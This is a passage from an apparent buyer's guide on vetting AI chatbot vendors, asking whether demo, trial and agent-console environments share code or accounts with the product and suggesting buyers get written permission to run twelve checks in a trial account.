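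- Do demos, trial accounts and agent consoles follow the same rules as the product, and do they share code, cookies or employee accounts with it?

For the last question, the vendor should be able to name the differences between the demo and the product and explain why each one makes the product safer. Yellow.ai's description of its production systems as having "different security configurations" would not be a sufficient answer. A buyer can also ask for written permission to run the twelve checks in a trial account, including its agent console, before signing the contract.
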